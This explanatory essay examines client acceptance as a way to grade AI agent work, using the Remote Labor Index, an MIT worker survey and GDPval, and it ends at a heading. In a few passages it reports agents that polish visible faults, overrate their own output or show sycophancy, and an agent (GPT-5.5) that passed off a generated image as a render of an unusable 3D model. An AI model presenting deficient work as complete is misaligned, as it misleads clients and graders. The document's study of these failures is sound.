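# Customer acceptance as the grading standard for AI agent deliverables

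## What it means to grade work by acceptance

An AI agent is an AI system that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a spreadsheet, with little human help. Agents now produce whole pieces of professional work, such as tax memos, market reports and product animations. One way to grade such work is to count it as a success if a paying client would accept it.

The deliverable is the finished set of files or text that an agent hands over in answer to a brief. The client is the person or organisation that commissions and pays for the work. Acceptance is the client's decision to take the deliverable as fulfilling the brief, without asking for it to be redone. The acceptance rate is the share of deliverables that clients accept.

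Procurement law defines acceptance more formally. In the US federal rules, *46.101 Definitions* describes it as the act by which an authorised government representative takes ownership of supplies, or approves services as partial or complete performance of a contract. This definition does not require the work to be good. The same rules classify shortfalls in quality separately. A "major nonconformance" is likely to make the supplies or services fail, or to materially reduce their usefulness for the intended purpose, while a minor one has little bearing on use.

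Grading agents also requires separating whether the client accepts a deliverable from whether the deliverable is sound. A deliverable is sound if it has no errors or omissions that would matter to a client who knew about them. A false acceptance occurs when a client accepts an unsound deliverable, often because of a latent defect, which is a fault that a reasonable inspection at handover would not reveal.

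### Real and hypothetical acceptance

Real acceptance involves a purchase. On Upwork, a large marketplace for freelance work, a client with a fixed-price contract has 14 days after the freelancer submits the work to pay or request changes. If the client does neither, the work counts as approved and the money goes to the freelancer automatically, according to Upwork's *Review and pay for fixed-price contracts and milestones*. The client can also pay less than the agreed sum or add a bonus. Requesting changes through the site holds the payment until the freelancer resubmits the work, which starts a new 14-day period.

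A real acceptance can mean that the client read the work carefully, glanced at it, or was away for two weeks and never reviewed it. Acceptance is useful evidence because money changed hands, but it is a noisier signal than the phrase "the client accepted the work" suggests.

Evaluations of AI agents mostly rely on hypothetical acceptance, in which a grader judges whether a client or manager would accept the work, but nobody actually buys it. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), for example, told its graders to judge AI versions of past freelance projects as "a reasonable client" would. This approach is practical because researchers can give the same project to a dozen agents, repeat the test when new models appear, and avoid selling untested work to people who need it.

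A real client knows what the work is for, has money at stake and will have to live with the result. A grader standing in for the client has none of that, but may have time set aside for finding faults and a reference deliverable, which is a professional's version of the same work. In *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* (2026), a review of three tests of economically valuable work, Florian Brand and Greg Burnham of the research group Epoch AI noted that little is known about what helps expert graders think like a customer with money at stake rather than judge superficial features of the output. For the Remote Labor Index, they found no description beyond the instruction to think this way.

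Marketing research gives some reason for this doubt. People tend to say they would pay more for a product than they do when the purchase is real, a gap researchers call hypothetical bias. In a meta-analysis of 77 studies, *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods*, Schmidt and Bijmolt (2020) estimated the average gap at 21% and found it was larger for expensive and specialty products.

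The figure can't be applied directly to agent work, because naming a price for a product is different from approving a finished report. A grader who compares the report with a professional's version may also well be harsher than a busy client. But the studies do show that hypothetical and real purchases can differ enough to be worth measuring. Anyone who reports a hypothetical acceptance rate as if clients had paid is assuming there is no difference.

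### Tests, rubrics and preferences

There are three other ways to grade work besides acceptance. The cheapest is an automatic test, a program that runs the deliverable or compares it with a stored answer and reports a pass or a fail. It gives the same result every time and costs almost nothing to repeat. But it only works when someone can write the test, and nobody can write one that settles whether a logo suits a bakery.

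A rubric is a written list of criteria for grading a deliverable. The grader may be a person or an automated judge, which is an AI system. APEX-Agents, a test of tasks in investment banking, consulting and corporate law, uses an automated judge to check a list of self-contained facts, and Brand and Burnham thought this reasonable for criteria so close to objective. Surge AI, a company that builds tests of professional work for AI, also uses rubrics. In its *DAYJOB* (2026), a set of 50 tax assignments, an attempt passes if it meets at least 95% of the criteria that tax experts wrote for the assignment.

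Graders can also compare two versions and say which they prefer. In OpenAI's GDPval, experts choose between an agent's output and a professional's, or call a tie. People find comparing easier than giving absolute marks. But preferring one version doesn't establish that either is fit to use, so a win means little unless the reference deliverable is trustworthy.

The best argument for acceptance is that it lets a grader count every visible flaw, including those no one foresaw when adding the project to the test. Before settling on the client's point of view, Mazeika and colleagues tried detailed rubrics for each project and found that a deliverable could satisfy its rubric and still fall below professional standards, especially in design work. A client will send back a brochure set in three clashing typefaces whether or not anyone wrote a criterion about typefaces.

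Acceptance also normally releases payment, so researchers can add up the prices of the accepted projects. An employer who has never heard of the test can understand the claim that an agent completed a fifth of a set of freelance jobs to a client's satisfaction, while few employers could make much use of a rubric average of 71%.

The last advantage of grading by acceptance is that it gives a definite answer. A report that meets 80% of its criteria might lack a page number or the correct total, and the percentage alone does not show which. A grader who must accept or refuse the report has to decide whether its faults matter enough to refuse it.

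That clear yes or no comes partly from the test's design, though. Upwork clients ask for revisions and pay reduced amounts. US procurement rules allow conditional acceptance, in which the government accepts incomplete or nonconforming work that the contractor must fix by a set date. A rubric can also produce a yes or no, as Surge AI's does with its 95% threshold, but the test designer then chooses the threshold and no client has endorsed it. The claims about unspecified qualities and money are stronger, but both depend on the client being able to see what is wrong with the work.

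### Qualities that a client cannot judge

Economists have studied that condition for half a century. In 1970 Phillip Nelson distinguished search goods, whose qualities a buyer can inspect before purchase, from experience goods, whose qualities the buyer learns only by using them. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) gives clothes as an example of a search good and wine as an example of an experience good. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) added credence goods, whose quality the buyer may be unable to judge even after use and has to take on trust.

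Dulleck and colleagues distinguish two senses of the term "credence good". In the first, buyers do not know what they need but can observe how well the thing they got serves them. Car repair is the standard example. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, describe a driver who paid to replace an engine that needed only an adjustment. The car runs, so the driver notices no difference. In the second sense, buyers know what they want but cannot tell whether they received it, as with tuna sold as dolphin-friendly.

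A single deliverable usually has qualities of every kind. With a financial model in a spreadsheet, for example, the client can see at handover whether it has the requested tabs and a readable layout. The client will find out through use whether the formulas still work when the inputs change, which may or may not happen within Upwork's 14 days. Without hiring a second accountant, many clients could never tell whether the model accounts for a lease correctly.

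One of Surge AI's tax assignments gives a clear example of a credence quality. Anna moved out of her condo in August 2024 and asks whether closing the sale in October 2026 or January 2027 would be better for her taxes. Under the usual rules, a seller who has lived in a home for at least two of the five years before the sale can exclude up to $250,000 of the gain from tax. An agent checked both dates and correctly concluded that either would satisfy the residence requirement.

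It did not mention that Anna would stop meeting the requirement around the end of August 2027. If the sale happened after that, she could lose the exclusion. OpenAI's Astra model missed the deadline in all five attempts, while Anthropic's Opus identified it in all five.

Anna is a character in a test, so nobody observed her accepting the memo, but she probably wouldn't send it back, because it answers her question correctly. She would notice the missing deadline only if she already knew about it, and then she would have needed the memo less. Whether the omission harms her depends partly on luck. It does no harm if she closes in October 2026, and she never learns of it. But if a buyer pulls out and the sale drags on for a year, she may find out from her tax bill, long after she paid for the advice.

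In another assignment in the set, an industrial silo-services company mistakenly assumes that it operates only in Alabama. Its dispatch log shows crews at work across five states, which affects where it owes tax. The client would expect a return covering Alabama alone, so even a conscientious grader who adopted the client's point of view would make the same mistake.

Advice of this sort is what economists call a credence good. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025), an experimental study of generative AI, applies the term to markets for expert services such as medical, financial and legal advice, in which AI now takes part.

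Most of the economic work concerns sellers who cheat, mainly through overtreatment, where an expert sells more than the buyer needs. *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods* (Chiu and Karni, 2020) even assumes that the repair always fixes the problem, so the buyer is unsure only whether all of it was necessary. Anna has the opposite problem, undertreatment, and an agent may omit a deadline without any motive. The part of the theory that applies to agent work is the gap in knowledge between seller and buyer.

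That gap has measurable effects. Dulleck and Kerschbamer cite a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to undergo one of seven major operations than a physician or a physician's family member. Patients in both groups presumably consented, so their consent alone could not have revealed the difference.

Dulleck and colleagues also tested remedies in a laboratory market with 936 participants. Some sellers had to provide quality sufficient for the buyer's need, a rule the experimenters called liability, while others could provide less. The experimenters separately varied whether sellers had to charge for the quality they provided, whether buyers could recognise sellers they had dealt with before, and whether buyers could choose among several sellers. Liability made the crucial difference to how well the market worked. Reputation had little influence, and competition lowered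 prices without raising efficiency, because sellers who were free to provide insufficient quality frequently did so. These were human sellers with money to gain, which limits the parallel with AI agents. The result still counts against the hope that buyers' repeated choices will by themselves drive out bad work in such markets.

### What an acceptance rate adds up

A short formula shows how false acceptances enter the score. Let c be the share of deliverables that are sound, s the acceptance rate for sound work and f the acceptance rate for unsound work. The overall acceptance rate A is then

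A = c·s + (1 − c)·f

Suppose an agent delivers 100 pieces of work, of which 60 are sound (c = 0.6). Clients accept 95% of the sound ones (s = 0.95) and reject the rest because of taste or changed plans. They also accept half of the unsound ones (f = 0.5). The agent's acceptance rate is 77%, and 20 of the 77 accepted deliverables are unsound. Now suppose f rises to 0.8 and nothing else changes.

| | f = 0.5 | f = 0.8 |
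|---|---|---|
| Sound deliverables accepted, out of 60 | 57 | 57 |
| Unsound deliverables accepted, out of 40 | 20 | 32 |
| All deliverables accepted, out of 100 | 77 | 89 |
| Unsound share of accepted work | 26% | 36% |

The score has climbed by 12 points although the agent produces no more sound work than before.

The value of f depends on the kind of fault. Half of the 40 unsound deliverables might have faults that almost any client would see, and clients might accept one of those 20. If the other 20 had latent defects and clients accepted 19 of them, they would have accepted 20 of the 40, so f = 0.5. An agent could raise f by fixing only the visible faults in work that also has hidden ones. Sycophancy, which is telling people what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy, can also raise f. So can replacing a specialist grader with someone untrained in the field, who will miss faults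 that the specialist would catch.

Acceptance rates can also rank agents in the wrong order. An agent with only 40 sound deliverables in 100 would score 86% if f were 0.8 (38 sound and 48 unsound accepted), higher than the 77% scored by the agent that produced 60 sound ones.

The formula can also be written as A = f + c·(s − f), which shows that the effect of c on the acceptance rate depends on the gap between s and f. If ten more of every 100 deliverables are sound, the acceptance rate rises by 4.5 points when f is 0.5 and by 1.5 points when f is 0.8. If clients accept unsound work as readily as sound work, f equals s, and the acceptance rate stays at 95% however much of the work is sound.

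## The Remote Labor Index: judging as a reasonable client

The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents projects that human freelancers had already finished, mostly for paying clients. The Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, and Scale AI, which supplies data and evaluations to AI developers, released it in October 2025. Its main score, which Mazeika and colleagues call the automation rate, is a hypothetical acceptance rate. It is the share of projects on which graders judge the agent's deliverable at least as good as the freelancer's and good enough for a reasonable client to accept.

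### Where the projects came from

The team recruited 358 freelancers through Upwork and bought samples of their past work, paying $41 a project on average. The freelancers had completed an average of 89 earlier jobs on the site. They supplied 550 projects, of which 207 remained in the final set of 240 after several rounds of review. Most of the other 33 were digital work that the researchers found online, whose makers gave permission and supplied a price and the number of hours worked.

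Each project has a brief, a folder of input files and the freelancer's own version as the reference deliverable. One brief asks for a 60-second animated advertisement for a tree-care company, set to the client's voice-over. Another asks for a browser game in which players merge falling objects. The median project took the freelancer 11.5 hours and cost $200. The averages are much higher, at 28.9 hours and $632.60, because a few projects were very large, with the most expensive costing $22,500. Together the projects were worth $143,991.

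The freelancers reported these figures themselves, and some of the prices are their estimates of a fair fee for redoing the work, not what a client paid. Brand and Burnham thought the hours could be biased but were reassured that the hours correlate well with pay. Any claim about the dollar value of accepted work is therefore approximate.

Upwork sorts work into 64 categories, and the final set covers 23 of them. Mazeika and colleagues left out projects that involve physical work, teamwork, or talking to the client, and projects with files that graders could not open in a web viewer. They dropped content writing because AI could already do many of those projects, which makes agents look less capable than they would on a random sample of freelance jobs. They also dropped most legal work because it contained personal information.

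The Remote Labor Index also excludes work whose results take time to judge, such as search engine optimisation, where the client has to wait for the website's ranking to change. This makes grading practical but removes many of the experience goods described earlier. The final set also has no accounting, tax law or structural engineering, but it has plenty of video, 3D modelling, graphic design and audio. A client can usually see that an animation stutters or hear that a voice sounds robotic. The index therefore tests acceptance mostly where it works best, and a high score would be little evidence of how well an agent handles advice like Anna's tax memo.

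### From the brief to a verdict

The agent receives the brief, the input files and a list of file formats that the graders' viewer can display. It works alone, under instructions not to ask questions, and hands in a folder of files.

A grader reads the brief and studies the freelancer's version first, then opens the agent's files beside it. The grader gives one of three scores and writes a justification:

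1. The agent's deliverable meets the brief less well than the reference does, or its quality is so much lower that it "would not be accepted by a reasonable client".
2. It satisfies the brief as well as the reference, and a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work.
3. It meets the standard for a 2 and also exceeds the reference in overall quality.

Scores of 2 and 3 count as successes. The wording combines two tests, whether the work is as good as the freelancer's and whether the client would accept it, and a deliverable can pass one and fail the other. None of the three scores quite fits a logo that is a little worse than the freelancer's but that the client would still take. This matters because the agents' deliverables cost an average of $2.34 to generate at launch, and someone who would refuse a plain logo at $200 might be glad to have it at $5. The scale doesn't account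 for a lower price, so the index is probably stricter than the market on this point.

The graders' training is more lenient about minor flaws. Graders are taught to view the reference within a "zone of acceptable error". If the freelancer's version has minor flaws or lacks a non-critical part, the grader must not mark the agent down for a similar omission. This is fair because a client usually accepted the freelancer's version as it was, but it ties the standard to what that client noticed. Mazeika and colleagues required every reference to be something a reasonable client would accept, and remarked that payment often guaranteed this. But if the client missed a serious fault and the grader takes it for a minor one, the agent can repeat the fault without penalty.

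Three graders judge each deliverable independently, and the majority decides. The researchers asked them to spend at most 20 minutes on each one, and they took 11.4 minutes on average, partly because they could stop as soon as they found a flaw that made the work unusable. At launch such flaws were common. Mazeika and colleagues reviewed about 400 evaluations and found poor quality in 45.6% of deliverables, missing parts in 35.7%, corrupt or unusable files in 17.6% and inconsistencies between files in 14.8%. One kind of failure was an 8-second video when the client wanted 8 minutes.

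A grader doesn't need 20 minutes to reject an obviously flawed deliverable. Accepting one takes longer, because the grader has to check all of it and find no serious problems, yet the time limit is the same whether the job took a freelancer two hours or 200. Mazeika and colleagues expected grading to need more time as agents improved.

### Checking the graders

The researchers checked by hand every deliverable that the graders had accepted. They could do this because even the best agent at launch succeeded on only six projects, or 2.5%. They did not report how many acceptances they overturned.

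To check for wrongful rejections, two of the researchers re-examined an agent's deliverable from each of 50 random projects and found no case in which graders had wrongly preferred the freelancer's version. They concluded, with 95% confidence, that such errors affected at most 5.8% of cases. This limit follows from the sample size, because if the true rate were 5.8%, the chance of drawing 50 cases without an error would be 0.942^50, or about 5%.

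That limit is loose relative to scores this low. If graders had wrongly rejected 5.8% of the work they turned down, an agent that scored 2.5% should have scored about 8%. The check makes a true rate of 20% very unlikely, but it can't rule out one three times the published figure. It also does little to detect latent defects, because the researchers looked at the same kind of files and asked the same question as the graders, though that may be enough for an animation.

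Mazeika and colleagues also revised the instructions until graders agreed with one another at least 85% of the time. With the final version, they reported 94.4% agreement. Graders who reject nearly everything will agree nearly all the time, whatever their skill. Suppose two graders each accept 3% of deliverables at random. They both accept 0.03 × 0.03 of the work and both reject 0.97 × 0.97 of it, so they agree 94.2% of the time.

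The paper does not contain that calculation. How much weight it deserves depends on how often individual graders said yes. The table shows what 94.4% observed agreement would mean at three such rates. Cohen's kappa, in the last column, is a standard measure of agreement beyond chance, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

| Share of work each grader accepts | Agreement by chance | Kappa if observed agreement is 94.4% |
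|---|---|---|
| 3% | 94.2% | 0.04 |
| 5% | 90.5% | 0.41 |
| 10% | 82.0% | 0.69 |

The published figures narrow this down a little. If 94.4% is how often two graders agreed on whether to accept or reject, they disagreed on 5.6% of deliverables, or about 13 in 240, while the best agent had six acceptances. Two graders can disagree only when one of them accepts, so the average grader must have accepted at least 2.8% of the work. Determining which row of the table applies would require the individual graders' acceptance rates.

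A separate exercise gives better evidence that the graders weren't guessing. They compared two agents' deliverables and could favour either one or call them equal. They gave the same answer 56.9% of the time, against 33% by chance, and picked opposite winners only 5.9% of the time. This shows that they could see differences in quality, but not that they agreed on which few deliverables deserved acceptance. An agreement figure for newer agents would be more informative, because two graders who each accept a fifth of the work at random agree only 68% of the time.

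### Scores since launch

Manus, a commercial AI agent, had the highest score at launch. In July 2026 the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported results for three newer models, led by Anthropic's Fable 5 at 15.8%. Scale Labs, Scale AI's research arm, listed higher scores by late 2026. The last column below gives each percentage as a number of projects out of 240.

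| Model or agent | Period of result | Automation rate | Accepted projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | October 2025 | 2.5% | 6 |
| Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 4.17% | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | July 2026 | 6.25% | 15 |
| Opus 4.8 | July 2026 | 8.33% | 20 |
| Fable 5 | July 2026 | 15.8% | 38 |
| Fable 5.1 | late 2026 | 17.92% | 43 |
| GPT-6 Astra | late 2026 | 20.83% | 50 |
| Opus 5.5 | late 2026 | 21.25% | 51 |

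Some accounts from July, including the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #76*, give Fable 5 a score of 16.1%. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, that figure covered only 218 of the 240 projects, because the US government restricted access to the model before the team could run the rest. If Fable 5 had failed all 22 remaining projects, its score would have been 14.6%.

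Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* notes that its scores come without confidence intervals. As a rough estimate, if the 240 projects were a random sample of similar work, 38 successes would be consistent with a true rate from about 12% to 21%. That range clearly separates Fable 5 from Manus, but Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra differ by only one project.

Part of the rise comes from giving the agents more time, more software and larger budgets. Brand and Burnham reported that the first agents had one hour per project and little relevant software, and suspected that the early scores understated what the models could do. By July 2026 each agent had up to 24 hours, a Linux desktop with more than 30 professional applications and a budget of $50 a project ($150 for Fable 5), up from $30 at launch. The table therefore shows the combined effect of changes in the models and in these resources, which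 may be all that matters to an employer deciding whether to use an agent.

Counting accepted projects can also overstate the performance of an agent whose successes are small jobs. The projects that Manus completed were worth $1,720, or about 1.2% of the total value, which is half the percentage it scored by number of projects.

For the July models, the Center for AI Safety found that agents' success rate did not fall as the freelancers' hours rose, and if anything rose slightly. It explains this by saying that agents and people find different things hard. A skilled musician can transcribe music quickly but agents still can't, while agents can finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours. That is plausible, but a fixed limit on grading time could produce the same pattern, since a long project has more places where a grader could miss a fault in a 20-minute inspection.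 Regrading some of the longest accepted projects without a time limit would help distinguish these explanations.

There is also less evidence that the newer acceptances are sound. Mazeika and colleagues audited every success when there were only a handful, but the July announcement contains no mention of a similar audit for Fable 5's 38 successes. Brand and Burnham pointed out in February that nobody had stated how many graders judged each deliverable in the rounds after launch.

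### An automated judge and a generated bathroom

Human grading is expensive, so the Center for AI Safety tried to replace it with an automated judge. This agent opens both deliverables in real applications, inspects them and decides whether a client would accept the AI's version. The team adjusted a single threshold until the judge accepted about as much work from four earlier models as people had (3.3%). They then ran it on two models not used in the adjustment.

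The judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work, while human graders accepted 6.25%. For Opus 4.8, the judge accepted 18.8% and human graders accepted 8.33%. The judge still ranked the models in nearly the same order as people, with a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 would be an identical order. The Center for AI Safety concluded that such a judge can track relative progress but can't replace people in measuring how much work an agent completes.

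The formula from the previous section shows that the judge's behaviour changed sharply. If the human verdicts are correct, f is the share of unacceptable work that the judge accepted. On the earlier models, f was at most about 3%, because the judge accepted only about 3% of all deliverables. On GPT-5.5, f was at least 12%. Even if the judge accepted everything that people accepted, the other 11.65 percentage points of its acceptance rate must have come from the 93.75% of deliverables that people rejected. The threshold had stayed the same, but the judge was much worse at catching the faults in the new deliverables.

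According to the Center for AI Safety, judging the work takes the same skill as doing it. A grader has to open a project in professional software and navigate it, which current agents do poorly. The center's example is an architecture project whose brief asked for a floor plan, furniture layouts and photorealistic renders of a redesigned bathroom, along with the 3D source files.

A render is a picture that software computes from a 3D model. GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom, but had made it with an image generator. Its 3D model was a set of misshapen blocks with no surface textures, and a reviewer had to open the model to see that it did not match the picture.

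Whether this counts as a latent defect depends on the client. An architect would open the file and see the problem in seconds. A homeowner with no 3D software would see a nice bathroom and might well approve it, then learn of the fault only after giving the model to someone who needed to build from it. The Center for AI Safety did not report how its automated judge graded this project. Still, the project shows why a render is poor evidence of the work behind it for any client.

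### The critic

The July agents also had the advantage of a critic, a second agent that reviewed each deliverable as a demanding client would. The Center for AI Safety added it after finding that agents tend to be too optimistic about their own output. The critic opened the files, took screenshots and checked the work against the brief. The first agent then revised until the critic approved the work or the money ran out.

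The Center for AI Safety reports that this improves results, but gives no scores with and without the critic. The improvement is probably real for much of the index. If the critic flags that an animation is out of step with its voice-over and the agent fixes it, the client gets a better animation, since the client is mostly buying what they can see and hear.

In the bathroom project, however, a critic that works mostly from screenshots may ask for better lighting in the picture and never notice that the model is useless. Each round of revision then makes the deliverable more likely to pass without fixing its main fault. This is the pattern described earlier, in which an agent raises f by repairing only the visible faults.

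The critic may also have contributed to the automated judge's mistakes. The Center for AI Safety presents it as part of the newer set-up, so GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 had probably revised their work to satisfy the AI critic before the AI judge graded it. If the critic and the judge overlook the same flaws, the judge will find few of those that remain. This is only a guess, and the judge's weakness with professional software could explain the overestimate by itself. Human graders were still much harder to satisfy, which is somewhat reassuring about the official scores.

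An experiment could test whether the critic improves the work or only how graders receive it. The same agent would do the same projects with and without the critic, and graders would judge both versions as usual. Specialists would then count the faults that matter in each version, such as wrong dimensions in a floor plan or broken geometry in a 3D model. If acceptance rose but the number of faults stayed the same, the critic would be improving only how graders receive the work.

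### How the graders differ from clients

The graders have some advantages over a real client. They have learned from training videos and documents what usually goes wrong in AI work, such as nonsensical lettering or a flat image where the brief required a scalable vector file. A bakery owner ordering a logo may not know what a vector file is until the logo comes out blurred on the shopfront.

Graders also see the freelancer's version, which a client never does. This matters most for omissions. A client may be content with four furniture layouts after forgetting that they asked for six, or with a lighting plan that lacks mounting heights because they never knew it should include them. A grader can spot the missing part much more easily with a professional's plan open on the same screen. If the freelancer got it right, the reference deliverable can let graders check qualities that the client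 could not have judged.

Unlike the client, the graders did not write the brief, so they can't tell whether a drawing matches what the client had in mind. The marketing research on hypothetical purchases suggests that they may also be more generous than a client because they spend no money.

The test also gives the agent no chance to revise its work. Brand and Burnham observed that real work involves repeated exchanges about goals and feedback, while the agent here works from one fixed set of instructions. An Upwork client who finds a misspelt name in an otherwise good brochure will ask for a correction and then accept it. In the index, the same brochure might fail. The automation rate may therefore be lower than the share of work that clients would accept after small corrections.

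Some of these differences raise the score and others lower it, and nobody can work out the net effect from the published results. It would help to send a sample of deliverables to people who regularly buy this kind of work, have them decide whether to pay real money for each one, and compare their decisions with the graders'.

It would also help to know who the graders are. Mazeika and colleagues describe them as trained workers and subject experts without saying how many there were of each, whereas Scale Labs calls them all trained experts. In a jewellery project that Scale AI described at launch, an agent had to change the cut of the diamond in a client's ring. It ignored the client's image and sent two newly generated rings that did not match each other. The graders' expertise hardly mattered at that stage, because anyone could have rejected work like this.

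In July, on what appears to be the same project, Fable 5 produced a ring that the Center for AI Safety considered far better than earlier attempts. On closer inspection, the organisation still judged it unprofessional because the prongs, the small claws that hold the stone, were crudely rounded. A customer admiring the rose-gold render might not look at the prongs, which a jeweller would check first.

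## Asking experienced workers: the MIT survey and GDPval

The graders in the Remote Labor Index stood in for clients. Two other large studies turned to people who do the work for a living, since they should recognise usable work in their own field. A survey from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) asked workers whether a manager would use an AI answer without changes. OpenAI's GDPval asked workers whether an AI model's deliverable or a professional's was better.

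### The survey

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) reports 60,845 ratings from workers, collected between September 2025 and July 2026. The tasks come from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of what people do in each occupation. The MIT team first had GPT-4 pick out the entries where a language model could cut a worker's time by at least 10%, about 63% of the catalogue. GPT-5 then turned these entries into self-contained scenarios of about 150 words. For example, the entry on scheduling shifts became a weekend at a 150-room hotel with a wedding, two absent housekeepers, a broken lift and a cap of 760 working hours. The results cover 12,078 scenarios for 6,648 entries.

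Each scenario had five answers, drawn from a pool of 41 language models released between June 2023 and August 2025. The models were instructed to write no more than 700 words so that workers would not have too much to read, and 84% of the answers were under 600.

The team recruited the workers through Prolific, a website that finds participants for research. They had to live in the US, have an approval rating of at least 75% on the site and have worked in the occupation for at least six months. The experience requirement excluded 13.7% of those who tried to take part. Each worker confirmed that a scenario was realistic and typical of the task, then rated the five answers without being told that AI had written them. The team dropped anyone who failed more than one of four attention checks, rushed, or contradicted themselves. In all, it discarded and replaced about 43% of its initial data.

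People who failed one attention check supplied 41% of the remaining ratings. They accepted answers at almost the same rate as those who passed every check, so dropping them would hardly change the result.

A bigger limitation is that almost every answer was scored by only one worker, so the survey can't show how often two people in the same job would agree. This also makes occupations hard to compare. Legal work had the lowest acceptance rate (49.8%) and installation, maintenance and repair the highest (69.0%), but the models may be worse at legal work, or people in legal jobs may grade more strictly.

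### Where the cut-off falls

The workers scored each answer from 1 to 9 according to how a hypothetical manager would view it.

| Score | Meaning | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Needs substantial or complete rework | about 10% at most |
| 4–6 | Useful after editing | about 30% at least |
| 7 | Usable as it is, meets the minimum | 10.3% |
| 8 | Usable as it is, as good as an average worker's | 22.7% |
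| 9 | Usable as it is, better than an average worker's | 27.0% |

Mertens and colleagues count a score of 7 or more as a success, which gives an acceptance rate of 60%. The rate falls to 49.7% with a cut-off of 8 and to 27% with a cut-off of 9. The table's shares for scores of 7 and 8 are the differences between successive rates. The first two rows are only bounds, derived from the tenth percentile score of 4.

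If the manager were willing to edit the answer, the cut-off would drop to 4 and the rate would rise to about 90%. The same ratings can therefore give a headline rate of 27%, 50%, 60% or 90%, depending on what the manager does next. Acceptance without changes corresponds to a rating of 7 or more, so the survey's hypothetical acceptance rate is 60%, although someone who had paid an average professional's fee might still refuse an answer rated 7.

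The workers rarely gave a 7, though. Of the answers they thought needed no editing, they rated 45% as better than an average worker's. Those ratings may be fair, since a model can produce clear, complete and thoroughly formatted prose. But workers who noticed no faults may also have seen no reason to give a lower score, in which case a 9 is little better than a 7 as evidence about faults they missed.

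The 60% also pools old and small models with the best ones. For the leading models, the acceptance rate on tasks that take a person about an hour and a half rose from roughly 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to more than 70% in the third quarter of 2025. Mertens and colleagues extend the trend to 2030 and project rates of 88–97% at the lowest cut-off and 78–91% at the highest. They call these figures upper bounds because they assume progress continues at the recent pace.

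### Why the survey accepts so much more than the Remote Labor Index

The best agent in the Remote Labor Index succeeded on 2.5% of projects in October 2025, weeks after the period in which the survey's leading models passed 70%. The two evaluations differ in almost every respect.

| | MIT survey | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 12,078 scenarios written by GPT-5 | 240 past projects, mostly freelance |
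| Median time for a person | 2.75 hours | 11.5 hours |
| Deliverable | Text of up to 700 words | Files such as video, audio and 3D models |
| Graders | One worker from the occupation | Three trained graders, majority decides |
| Reference deliverable | None | The freelancer's version |
| Question | Would a manager use it without edits? | Is it as good as the freelancer's, and would a reasonable client accept it? |

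Task length explains little of the gap. In the survey, the acceptance rate fell by only about 6.6 percentage points for each tenfold increase in task length. The median freelance project was about four times as long as the median survey task, which would lower the rate by about 4 points. The wording of the question explains some more of the gap. "As good as the freelancer's" is closer to an 8 than to a 7 on the survey's scale, and raising the cut-off from 7 to 8 lowers the acceptance rate by about 10 points.

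Most of the difference probably comes from the choice of tasks and the kind of deliverable. The MIT team kept only tasks where a language model was likely to help, while the Remote Labor Index left out content writing because a language model was likely to help with it.

Text also gives a model fewer ways to fail. One four-hour scenario calls for a 10–12 slide status report for executives. Under the survey's rules the model could only write out what the slides would contain, so workers had no presentation to check for layout faults such as text running off the edge. Another scenario calls for the design of a training session on new login procedures, including a quick-reference guide and a short quiz. Mertens and colleagues print as a good example an answer with instructions to send staff links to both, but it contains neither. That's defensible because the brief was to design a session, but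 a client who had commissioned the training would still have to write the guide and the quiz.

The workers did catch errors that the scenario let them check. In a restaurant scenario, two groups of guests share a $12 plate of calamari at half price, so each group should pay $3. One model charged each group $6. The worker who rated this response noted factual errors, and Mertens and colleagues print it as an example of a bad answer.

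A restaurant bill takes five minutes, and a grader can check it line by line. One of the longest scenarios asks for a nine-month programme to prepare factory staff for leadership, which the worker thought would take a week to design. A model can write a 700-word plan that reads well and covers every heading, but nobody will know whether the programme works until a company has run it.

Missed faults may help explain why acceptance falls so little as tasks get longer, as they may in the Remote Labor Index. In earlier work by METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, success on software and research tasks fell about four times as steeply with length. Mertens and colleagues tested several explanations for the difference, including errors in the workers' estimates of length, and thought the most important one might be that METR's tasks are more deterministic. Deterministic tasks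 are also easier to grade, so both this explanation and the one about missed faults could be true.

### Specialists comparing unlabelled work

Each judgement in GDPval involves more work than one in the MIT survey. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, which professionals wrote from their own work experience. OpenAI published 220 of the tasks and based its main results on them. A task takes a professional about seven hours on average and usually produces a file, such as a spreadsheet, a slide deck or a PDF.

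The professionals had at least four years of experience in their occupation and averaged 14. OpenAI also required a video interview, a background check and a quiz, and accepted fewer than 10% of applicants to write tasks. Other specialists from the same occupation graded the work. They saw the brief, the input files and two or more unlabelled deliverables, then ranked the deliverables and justified the ranking in writing. At launch, each model did every task three times, and three graders judged each attempt.

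Graders took more than an hour per comparison on average, and 109 minutes the first time they saw a task. The Remote Labor Index has a 20-minute limit. The blinding was imperfect because OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person, and Grok sometimes included its own name.

Even with this much time, the specialists agreed with one another only 71% of the time. Agreement between two graders is one minus the gap between their scores, where a preference for the AI scores 1, a tie 0.5 and a preference for the professional 0. A tie and a preference therefore count as half agreement. If there were no ties, two graders who flipped coins would reach 50%, and two who each picked the professional at random 70% of the time would reach 58%. The specialists did better than chance, but the result for a single deliverable still depends a good deal on who grades it, while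 averages over hundreds of comparisons are steadier.

OpenAI also trained an automated judge, built on GPT-5, which agreed with the specialists 66% of the time. This is only 5 percentage points less than the specialists agreed with each other, but the judge did worse on the output of OpenAI's stronger models. Patwardhan and colleagues connect this with evidence that models tend to score their own output higher. They still recommend human experts for grading.

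### The scores since 2025

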